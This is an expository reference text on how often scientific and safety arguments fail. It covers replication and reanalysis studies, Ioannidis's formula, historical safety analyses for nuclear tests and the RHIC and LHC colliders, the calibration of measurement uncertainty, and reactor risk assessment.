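*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), part of SCORE, took a random sample of 600 papers, balanced across fields. Only 144 had data available. The team could rebuild the data for another 38 from the original sources, and assessed 143 papers in all. In the published version, 53.6% reproduced exactly and 73.5% at least approximately, which generally meant within 15% of the original numbers.

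Many of the failures may come from missing information rather than wrong numbers. In an earlier manuscript with slightly different totals, 88% of papers reproduced at least approximately when the team had both data and code. That fell to 73% when the team had to write the code, and to 38% when it also had to rebuild the data. *The academic impact of Open Science* describes a project that reproduced 11 of 35 articles unaided and another 11 with the authors' help. The 12% failure rate for papers with data and code is therefore a better guide to how often papers contain mistakes, although authors who share everything may also be unusually careful.

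Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reran the analyses in 110 recent articles from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. About 85% reproduced, which the team considers an optimistic upper limit for these fields. A successful rerun shows only that the code produces the published numbers. When the team read the code, they found errors in about 25% of the studies, including large-scale duplication of observations and a mislabelled treatment variable. Not all of these errors affected the conclusions. The team probably missed other errors, because many authors had not shared their raw data.

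### Reanalysing the data by other methods

In SCORE's reanalysis project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently tested one claim from each of 100 studies. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an inconclusive one in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. Effect sizes matched less often, with 34% of the reanalyses coming within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect and 57% within 0.2.

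Reanalysts in Brodeur and colleagues' study could choose their own checks, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. The rate was 78% when they changed how they measured the supposed cause, but 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome. More experienced teams found less robust results, so the overall rate might have been lower if every team had been that experienced. But the median effect was 99% of its original size, and only three studies lost all their significant results. Many of the estimates that lost significance in other studies probably moved only slightly across the threshold.

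### Collecting new data

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals, using the original materials where possible and asking the original authors to review the plans. Only 36% of the replications found a significant effect, compared with 97% of the original studies. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The sample was not fully random, since teams picked studies that suited their skills from a limited pool.

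Camerer and colleagues later repeated economics experiments (2016) and social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (2018). Brodeur and colleagues report "replication rates" of 50% to 66% for these two projects and the psychology project. These figures seem to be the sizes of the repeated effects relative to the originals, because only 36% of the psychology studies replicated.

The largest test across these fields is SCORE's, reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% of the papers when each paper counts equally. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics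 to 63.1% in education, but the samples were small enough that chance could explain the differences. Teams finished replications for only 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, mostly those that were feasible with the available time and money. It is unknown whether studies that need more time or money would replicate more or less often.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 definitions, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest required the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error, so a replication that found a much larger effect also counted as a failure. The most lenient pooled the old and new data, which favours success because the old data had already supported the claim.

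Medical laboratory research may be no more reliable. Tyner and colleagues describe the results of the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology (2021) as similar to those in the social sciences. The Open Science Collaboration also mentions two companies that replicated only 11% and 25% of landmark findings in cell biology, but the companies published too few details for anyone to judge why the rates were so low.

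### What a failed replication shows

A replication can miss a real effect because its sample is too small or unrepresentative by chance, so if half of the replications fail, that does not mean half of the original findings are false. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Tyner and colleagues' replications had an average power of about 93% to detect effects of the published size, so about 93% of them should have succeeded if every original paper had been right about its effect.

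This reply depends on the published effect sizes being accurate, but they were probably too large. The median replication had a sample of 545, which gives only about a 65% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. A nonexistent effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing significant in the original direction. A success rate of 49.3% therefore implies that about 52% of the original findings were real if the replications detected 93% of real effects, and about 75% if they detected only 65%.

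Conditions may also have changed since the original study. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study that used President Obama to test Americans' political behaviour. Someone repeating it today could use Obama or the current president, and the right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered. When a replication fails, defenders of the original finding can nearly always point to some such difference.

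Changed conditions probably explain some failures. In 9.7% of the papers in Tyner and colleagues' study, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% if the true effects were zero. But the Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence predicted success better than either team's experience did, which is evidence against blaming failures on unskilled replicators. It also argues that researchers who cannot state the conditions for an effect do not fully understand it. An effect that disappears for unknown reasons is nearly as unhelpful as a false one to someone who wants to apply the finding elsewhere.

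### Ioannidis's formula

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, had predicted a high failure rate before these projects began. His formula for the share of positive findings that are true is:

(1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

R, the prior odds, is the number of true relationships a field tests divided by the number of false ones. The false-alarm rate, α, is the chance that a test finds a relationship where none exists, and is usually 0.05. β is the chance that a test misses a true relationship, so the test's power is 1 − β.

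If a field tests 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true and 1,000 are false, the ratio of true to false hypotheses (R) is 0.1. With a power of 0.5, researchers detect 50 of the true ones. With α at 0.05, they also get 50 false alarms, so half of their positive findings are false, even though only 5% of the false hypotheses produced a false alarm.

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a simpler version, in which a positive study multiplies the odds that a finding is true by (1 − β)/α. In this example, it raises them tenfold, from 0.1 to 1. A second, independent positive study raises them to 10, or a probability of 91%. For this reason, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argue that even a few replications make a finding much more likely to be true. They also cite a survey of 166 links between genes and common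 diseases that had each been studied at least three times, of which only six replicated consistently.

The chance that a significant finding is true depends heavily on the prior odds. Ioannidis imagines a search for genes linked to schizophrenia that tests 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which have a real effect. If the study has 60% power, a variant that just reaches significance has only a 12 in 10,000 chance of having a real effect. If ten teams run the same search and at least one finds a significant link, he puts the chance that it is real at 1.5 in 10,000. His own formula for several teams gives about 2.5 in 10,000, so his figure appears to be a mistake, though it does not affect his point.

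### Selective publication

The basic formula assumes that researchers report every test honestly. Ioannidis adds a bias term, u, for the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive, for instance by trying several analyses and publishing only the one that worked. In the field with 1,100 hypotheses, a bias of 10% adds five true findings and 95 false ones. The share of positive findings that are true falls from 50% to 27.5%.

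| Prior odds (R) | True findings, no bias | True findings, 10% bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 4% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 0.4% |

*Power 0.5, α = 0.05*

Larger samples cannot remove errors caused by bias. Suppose R is the ratio of true to false relationships among those tested, and u is the share of analyses that would otherwise have found nothing but are reported as findings because of bias. Even if the false positive rate (α) and the false negative rate (β) fell to zero, the share of reported findings that are true could not exceed R/(R + u), which is 50% when R and u are both 0.1.

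There is strong evidence of selection for statistically significant results. In 200 of the SCORE papers, about 90% of the 3,066 claims were significant. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would produce significant results only about 80% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues found an unusual number of published results just beyond the significance threshold, but no such excess in their reanalyses.

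Selection also exaggerates true effects. A typical original study in Tyner and colleagues' sample had 206 observations, so a correlation had to reach about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size can report a significant result only by overestimating it. Replications would then find smaller effects even if nobody had made a mistake.

The size of the problem depends on R and u, which nobody has measured directly. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but consider Ioannidis's proof partly circular. They think his model gives studies so little weight as evidence that most findings are bound to come out as probably false. Ioannidis (2007) replies that his examples range from 0.1% to 85% true, depending on the type of research,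 and that the share of true findings would probably stay below half for most small or non-randomised studies even without bias.

Other critics object that effects are not simply present or absent. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (Neves, Tan and Amaral, 2022) simulated fields with effects of all sizes and counted only those above a minimum size as true. In one version, the share of true findings fell from 85% to 76% for a well-run clinical trial, and from 20% to 17% for an exploratory study of disease in a population. The objection therefore does not show that published findings are more reliable than Ioannidis estimated. But the simulations used his values for prior odds and bias, so they did not test these assumptions, which matter most.

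### What carries over to risk arguments

These replication rates are a poor guide to risk arguments. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard et al., 2025) found that 67% of 49 large repeat projects were in the social sciences and only 12% in the physical sciences. A theoretical calculation about a particle collider also has no sample of people that could be unrepresentative. However, a risk estimate based on published experiments can inherit their exaggerated effects.

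Reanalysis resembles risk analysis more closely, because a risk analyst also has to choose among several defensible models. The SCORE reanalysts agreed on the conclusion much more often than on the numerical estimate, and a risk report usually depends on its estimate. However, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would count as disagreement in SCORE, whereas a risk estimate may still be useful if it is wrong by a factor of two.

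The effect of low prior odds carries over more directly, and it makes alarming reports less credible than reassuring ones. Suppose physicists examine 1,000 proposed ways for an experiment to destroy the world, only one of which is real. If their analyses have a 90% chance of recognising the real danger and wrongly find a danger in 1% of the harmless cases, they would raise about ten false alarms, so an alarm would have only about an 8% chance of being right. An all-clear would be wrong about once in 10,000 times, which is still far more often than once in a billion.

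Selective reporting can make all-clears less reliable too. If the physicists want the experiment to go ahead and turn half of their alarms into all-clears by trying other models, an all-clear will be wrong about once in 1,800 times. Someone who sees only the final report cannot tell that they did this. To guard against selective reporting, Tyner and colleagues had other researchers review each replication plan in advance, and registered the plans. Risk analysts could similarly commit to a model before they know what number it will give.

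## Mistaken safety calculations in weapons tests and particle physics

Physicists have written a few real reports like the one-in-a-billion report, first about nuclear weapons and later about particle colliders. The writers were experts who knew that a mistake could kill people, and other experts later examined much of their work.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and other physicists met at Berkeley to study whether a fission bomb was possible. Horgan, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, traces the fear that a fission explosion might ignite the atmosphere to Teller's worries during these discussions. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread around the world.

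Konopinski, Marvin and Teller later argued in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, that a nuclear bomb would not set off a chain reaction in the air. They compared the energy that fusion would release at each temperature with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, for example by assuming that nuclei react every time they collide. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. They were worried, however, that the ratio of losses to gains, or "safety factor", shrank as the air grew hotter and was below three at around 100 billion degrees. According to the abstract, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs far larger than those then under consideration could produce such a temperature, and even with larger bombs, electrons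 would pass so much energy to light that a chain reaction in air would be impossible.

The report also acknowledges a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than the one it analysed. It calls for further work because the argument is complex and has little experimental support. It warns that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

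Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers LA-602 fairly definitive but points out that it contains no probability of catastrophe and no results from which to derive one. A famous probability comes instead from the writer Pearl Buck, who reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the wartime project, would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Compton's figure as one in three million, nine times smaller, and mentions that the physicist H. C. Dudley recalled Buck's interview with Compton in a 1975 article, "The Ultimate Catastrophe".

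Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large, because no plausible process could create the conditions for ignition. An apparently sound analysis had become associated with a number that nobody had calculated. Ord and colleagues' correction cannot be applied to such a number, because there is no underlying argument for which a reader could estimate the chance of error.

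### Castle Bravo

Exaggerating the rates of known reactions, as LA-602 did, offers no protection if the analysis leaves out a reaction that matters. An omission of this kind had serious consequences on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a thermonuclear device, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, where one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

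Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of the isotope lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. The explosion revealed the mistake. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat. One of the boat's crew died, and the test caused an international incident.

Castle Bravo is a clear case of an argument failing because its model was wrong, and it happened in a hard science, among people who knew that the stakes were high. But its designers wanted a best estimate of the yield, whereas a safety report is meant to show that something will not happen, and can use assumptions that deliberately overstate the danger.

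### Strangelets and the cosmic-ray argument

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The public worried mainly about strange matter, a hypothetical substance containing a third type of quark besides the two in ordinary nuclei. A small clump of it is called a strangelet. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had converted the whole Earth. A positively charged one would be harmless, because it would collect electrons and sit in a material like any other nucleus.

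Brookhaven commissioned a review from four physicists. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) concluded that well-established physical laws firmly exclude such a catastrophe. Besides theory, it relied on the cosmic-ray argument, which Hut and Rees had applied to another collider scenario in 1983. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, sometimes with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist.

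Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in the argument that colliders are safe because the Moon has survived cosmic rays. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon strikes a nucleus at rest, so any strangelet it creates may fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up in its next collision. In RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out slowly enough to survive. Dar and colleagues put the limit for survival at about a tenth of the speed of light. The Moon might therefore have survived many collisions that would have been fatal in a collider.

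To close the loophole, they considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift in the surrounding gas and eventually become part of a new star. The star would turn into strange matter, probably in an explosion like a supernova, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do.

Suppose that each collision at RHIC has a one in 10^19 chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. By Dar and colleagues' estimates, about one Sun-like star in 1,000 would then contain one. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, that would destroy 25 million stars over 10 billion years, or 2.5 every 1,000 years. The observed supernova rate is below five every 1,000 years, and they judged that astronomers could not have overlooked an extra source half that large. The chance per collision must therefore be below one in 10^19. RHIC would make about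 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, so the annual risk is below:

2 × 10^10 × 10^-19 = 2 × 10^-9

The bound relies on estimates of the amount of lead in cosmic rays, the strength of galactic magnetic fields, star formation and much else. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps and put the chance of an error somewhere in the chain at 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the bound.

A bound of this kind also depends on how often similar collisions have occurred in nature. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for collisions of lead nuclei at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, because cosmic rays with so much energy are rare. The planned number of collisions was similar, so the same method would give an annual bound of about one in 10,000. The weaker bound is not evidence that strangelets are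 more likely at the LHC, but the astronomical argument alone could not give much reassurance there, and Dar and colleagues advised improving it.

### How physicists described the bounds

Kent mainly objected to what physicists considered a safe bound. Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But at their bound of 2 × 10^-9 a year, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years is one, so the bound is compatible with the Earth's destruction during that period.

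Busza and colleagues made a larger mistake in the first version of their review. Under one set of assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the risk over RHIC's ten-year life was below about one in 10,000, and they called this "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk of one in 10,000 corresponds to 600,000 expected deaths.

Kent suspects they misread their own calculation. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, then by their figures about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed on the Moon during its lifetime, and its chance of surviving would have been e^-10,000, which is practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe. But if the risk at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be only one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance (e^-1) of surviving, so its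 survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions and declined to decide what risk was acceptable. They also refined the calculation, which lowered the figure by a factor of ten to 60,000 expected deaths under their most pessimistic assumptions. Dar and colleagues' main bound corresponds to 120 deaths over ten years. Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the original review. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

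Kent compared these bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, which sets a limit of one in a million per year on the risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people. An equally strict limit on the risk of killing everyone would be well below 10^-15 per year, and Dar and colleagues' bound is two million times 10^-15. De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. As Kent acknowledges, the product is not a forecast of deaths, because the true risk may be zero. But someone who relies on the bound alone cannot rule out a risk just below it, so they have to ask whether they would accept that risk.

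In the same paper, Kent mistakenly doubled the most pessimistic of Busza and colleagues' bounds, and corrected this in 2015 after a reader's query. The correction seems to contain another error, because Kent multiplies a bound of one in 100,000 by e^-1 and writes one in 36,788 instead of about one in 272,000. Neither error affects the argument, but they show how easily even a careful critic of risk calculations can make mistakes in them.

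### What survivors can infer from surviving

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out a gap in the cosmic-ray argument when RHIC had been running for five years. If natural collisions destroyed 999 of 1,000 inhabited planets, the people on the last planet would still look back on billions of years without a catastrophe, just as people would in a universe where catastrophes never happen. Observers can therefore infer little about how dangerous the universe is from their own planet's survival, because every observer lives on a planet that has survived.

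The gap is easy to fill for strangelets, because astronomers could tell if strange matter had converted Mars or a distant star, and people on Earth would most likely still be alive to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom themselves used the survival of the other planets and the great age of many stars as evidence. Dar and colleagues' bound relies on supernova rates in other galaxies, so it mostly avoids the problem too.

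Vacuum decay, the scenario that Hut and Rees had examined, is harder to rule out by observation. Space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and a violent enough collision might start a bubble of lower-energy space that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Nobody could see such a bubble coming, so the fact that we see no destruction elsewhere is not evidence that bubbles are rare.

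Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, they reasoned, most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place less than once in a billion years. Combined with the Brookhaven review's estimate that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, this put the accelerator risk below 10^-12 a year.

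Kent's *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* claims that this correction contains a "fundamental error". If observers appear 4.6 billion years after their planet forms, and catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate, then early and late planets have the same chance of surviving until observers appear. The formation date therefore cannot be used to infer the rate. Tegmark and Bostrom's equation is valid only if catastrophes also prevent planets from forming, which an asteroid or a black hole would not generally do.

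Kent is right about most of the dangers on their list, but the objection is weaker for vacuum decay, since no planet could form in a region that a bubble had swept through. The extended version of their paper, in which they thank Kent for spotting loopholes in an earlier draft, depends on the formation date mainly for that case. His other objection is harder to answer. The Brookhaven physicists had said that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, natural catastrophes might be only ten times as frequent as those from accelerators. That would weaken the bound from 10^-12 to 10^-10.

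Ord and colleagues cite the survivorship problem as a demonstrated flaw in an argument that had been pivotal to RHIC's approval. For strangelets, the flaw was closer to a repairable gap, because other evidence supported the same conclusion. For vacuum decay, the gap may not be fully repaired, because the repair depends on a bound that Kent disputes.

### Black holes at the LHC

The safety argument about black holes changed even more often. Johnson (2016), a legal scholar, recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that in 1999 physicists ruled out the production of black holes in any collider for the foreseeable future. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might produce them, under certain assumptions about hidden dimensions of space. In 2003 a CERN group replied that any black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but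 nobody had observed. A year later a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

The result was a 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. As Ord and colleagues describe it, they built three layers of argument, each of which matters only if the previous ones fail:

- Several different physical theories imply that a microscopic black hole would decay almost immediately.
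- If black holes are stable, cosmic rays must have made them too. Any that kept an electric charge would have been captured by the Earth, which still exists. Only black holes that quickly lose their charge could therefore pass harmlessly through the Earth when cosmic rays make them and yet be dangerous when a collider does. Known physics suggests that a black hole unable to decay would also be unable to lose its charge in this way.
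- If black holes are both stable and neutral, their growth depends on the size of the hidden dimensions. Below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it. Above that size it could grow quickly, but it would then also destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that trap such particles, far sooner than astronomers observe.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any one of its parts.

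Johnson sees the sequence of abandoned arguments as possible evidence that CERN's physicists were working towards a conclusion they had already chosen. All five members of CERN's 2007 safety group, including Mangano, came from its theory division, and Giddings expected a visiting position there. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on one of the safety reports, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the reviews were a "foregone conclusion" because every new worry led back to the cosmic-ray argument.

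Honest correction would also produce this sequence, and each new argument was better than the one it replaced. The lack of outside reviewers is a more serious weakness, because people who share training and assumptions tend to miss the same things. In 2007, for example, an LHC magnet unit failed explosively in a test because its designers at the American laboratory Fermilab had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Nobody had caught the mistake in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002.

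Courts did not provide an outside check either. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) found that no lawsuit against the LHC had led to a ruling on its safety, because every case had run into questions of jurisdiction.

### The expected-deaths inequality

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues turned their lower limit on the risk, P(X|¬A) × P(¬A), into a condition for accepting it. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if *l* is the largest acceptable number of expected deaths:

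P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10^-10 × *l*

To keep expected deaths below 1,000, the chance that the argument fails multiplied by the chance of disaster if it fails has to stay below about 1.5 × 10^-7. Ord and colleagues suppose, generously in their view, that only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's contains a serious error. The chance of disaster if the argument fails would then have to be below 0.15%. With the failure rate they usually assume, one in 1,000, it would have to be below 0.015%.

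A limit of 1,000 deaths is lenient. Kent guessed that most people would refuse to run RHIC if it were certain to kill more than about ten. If the limit for the LHC were ten deaths, and the chance of the safety argument failing were still one in 10,000, the chance of disaster if the argument failed would have to be below about one in 65,000.

Ord and colleagues thought that assuming even 0.15% without a substantive argument was too bold, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the last word. The main dispute is whether the astronomical observations supply such an argument.

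### Whether astronomy covers failures of theory

The physicists' safety papers answer the charge that their theories might be wrong. Dar and colleagues stressed that they had relied only on "existing empirical knowledge", not on a theoretical understanding of nuclear collisions. If some unknown law allows dangerous strangelets, the same law applies to cosmic rays, and stars should be disappearing. Giddings and Mangano argue in the same way in the third layer of their case, where they assume that the theory of black-hole decay has failed.

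The astronomical observations protect well against one kind of failure, an error in the theory. Even if a theorist is completely wrong about whether strangelets are stable, the stars still exist. Such an error could lead to disaster only if the unknown physics made the collider dangerous but left every natural target that astronomers have examined unharmed. The observations therefore make P(X|¬A) much smaller than it would be without them.

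But interpreting the observations also takes theory, because someone has to calculate how fast a strangelet would move, whether it would survive a collision and where it would end up. The Moon argument failed on the first of these, when Dar and colleagues asked about speed. Kent therefore warned that the theoretical and empirical arguments are not independent, since unexpected physics might undermine both. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* adds that Busza and colleagues accept in their revised review that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties could invalidate every empirical bound.

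Such loopholes vary in plausibility. Dar and colleagues describe one that would defeat their own argument, in which strangelets remain stable only up to about the mass of the Earth. A star could then contain a strange core as heavy as the Earth that astronomers would find hard to detect. They dismissed the idea as contrived because the underlying quantities would have to be tuned to one part in 10^49 to put the limit there. The difference in speed required no such coincidence, since it followed from the geometry of the collisions.

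Astronomical evidence therefore justifies a far lower risk estimate than theory alone, but it hardly justifies taking a figure such as 10^-9 or 10^-12 at face value. The remaining risk depends mostly on whether some ordinary loophole, like the difference in speed, is still undiscovered. The evidence is strongest for black holes, where Giddings and Mangano addressed the speed problem by choosing stars dense enough to stop fast particles. It is weakest for vacuum decay, because there are no visible destroyed objects to count.

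### Why these cases give no error rate

Castle Bravo and the collider debates show that serious analyses by leading physicists can fail, or can contain gaps that their authors and reviewers overlook. Of five arguments discussed in this section, four drew serious corrections or objections (the Bravo yield prediction, the Moon argument, the 1999 assurance about black holes and the 10^-12 bound), and one, LA-602, has held up. Four out of five is not an error rate, since people remember these analyses largely because something went wrong or because the subject was frightening. Philosophy papers rarely mention yield predictions that proved accurate or safety reports that nobody had reason to question.

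Selection can also make errors look rarer than they are. Critics such as Kent checked the collider papers line by line, but most risk reports never receive that attention, so their flaws may stay hidden. Nobody knows whether this effect is larger than the opposite one.

A proper error rate needs a denominator fixed before anyone looks at the results. For weapons, it could be every nuclear test for which the designers recorded a predicted range of yields before firing. Castle Bravo would then count as one miss, and historians could count the others. That rate would measure errors in yield predictions, but would be little help in judging whether an argument that something cannot happen is sound.

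Outcomes are almost useless for estimating how often safety arguments are wrong. Even if the LHC had a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth each year, it would have a 99.9% chance of running for ten years without doing so, and nobody would be left to record a failure. The denominator would have to be the arguments themselves, such as every quantitative assessment of a catastrophic risk that a given set of laboratories and regulators commissioned over several decades, whether or not it caused controversy. Independent teams could then check a random sample, as in the study of calculation errors proposed earlier, but also look for errors in the theories and models.

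## Stated uncertainty compared with what later happened

Nobody has a fair count of failed collider safety arguments, but many other scientific claims include a number that can be checked against later events, so the failures can be counted as a share of all the claims made. Physicists publish measurements with an estimate of how wrong they might be, and better instruments eventually show whether that estimate was realistic. Engineers publish estimated accident rates for reactors and spacecraft, which anyone can compare with the accidents that happen.

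### How often measurements miss

Scientists usually report a measurement with a standard error, which describes how far the result is likely to be from the true value. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the true value is more than one standard error away about 32% of the time, more than two away about 5% of the time, and more than five away about once in 1.7 million measurements.

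Measurements miss by large margins far more often than their stated uncertainties imply. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined the history of quantities such as the speed of light and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that about 2% of new results should have been more than 2.3 standard errors from the old ones, but between 10% and 40% were.

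Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared old measurements in particle and nuclear physics with newer ones that were at least four times as precise. The 1961 value for the electron's mass, for example, was 3.3 standard errors from the 1990 value. Between 15% and 30% of the old results were more than two standard errors from the newer values, and about 5% were more than four away, some 700 times the share expected under a normal distribution. The true share of large misses was probably higher, because he excluded misses of ten standard errors or more as major mistakes.

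The largest study, Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016), covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey compared measurements of the same quantity in pairs and divided each difference by the combined standard error, √(u₁² + u₂²), where u₁ and u₂ are the standard errors of the two measurements. For example, 10.0 ± 0.3 and 11.0 ± 0.4 have a combined standard error of 0.5, so they differ by two standard errors.

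| Pairs that differ by more than | 2 standard errors | 3 standard errors | 5 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

Some of the medical disagreements are not errors, because the studies had different patients or defined side effects differently. The physics figures may be too low. Measurements published close together in time agree better than those published years apart, which suggests that expectations or shared methods influence the results. The comparisons between laboratories, where nobody knew what answer to expect, show the most disagreement.

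In particle physics, most error bars seem to be about the right size, but a minority of measurements contain a mistake that the error bar does not cover at all. Lengthening every error bar by about 42% would explain why 16% of pairs of measurements differ by more than two standard errors, but it would not explain the larger disagreements. Only about 0.04% of pairs should then differ by more than five standard errors, and the actual share is over 50 times that.

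These mistakes are argument failures, and careful laboratories make them too. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard errors from the accepted one. The cause, a plausible but wrong assumption about one part of the apparatus, took eight years to find. Several measurements of radioactive decay at the institute's American counterpart disagreed for years with those made elsewhere, because a ring that held the samples in place had been slowly slipping for 35 years.

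Risk estimates often rely on a safety margin measured in standard errors. If a design is safe unless a measurement is off by more than five standard errors, the bell curve gives a one in 1.7 million chance that the margin is too small. Bailey's data suggest the chance is between about one in 1,000, for the most consistent laboratories, and one in eight.

Forecasters do worse. Shlyakhter compared the United Nations' 1973 population projections with actual populations in 1985, and American energy projections with actual use in 1990. In the distribution that best fits both sets, almost half of the outcomes are more than two standard deviations from the forecast. The forecasters gave only high and low values, so he had to assume they saw a 68% chance that the outcome would fall within that range. If they meant a higher probability, their record is even worse. The energy forecasts made in 1987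 were somewhat closer than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so they missed by about as many standard deviations.

### How engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown

Early estimates of reactor risk were little more than guesses. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 report used a poll of experts to estimate the chance of a disastrous release at around one in a million per reactor per year, with the caveat that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

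In 1966 the manufacturer General Electric calculated the same probability for a catastrophic failure. According to *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014), the company reasoned that each of three major subsystems would fail once in 100 years, and multiplied the three probabilities. This is the same method as the tank calculation at the start of this reference, with subsystems in place of valves, and it is valid only if nothing can disable all three at once.

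Probabilistic risk assessment is a more thorough version of this reasoning. Analysts first draw an event tree, which starts from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches on whether each safety system works. For each system they then draw a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to the component failures that could cause it.

Suppose emergency cooling fails if both its pumps fail or if a shared valve sticks. Each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking. Both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times, so the system fails about 1.1 times in 1,000. If the pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, this path leads to a meltdown about 1.1 times in a million years. Analysts add up all such paths, so any path they overlook makes the total too low.

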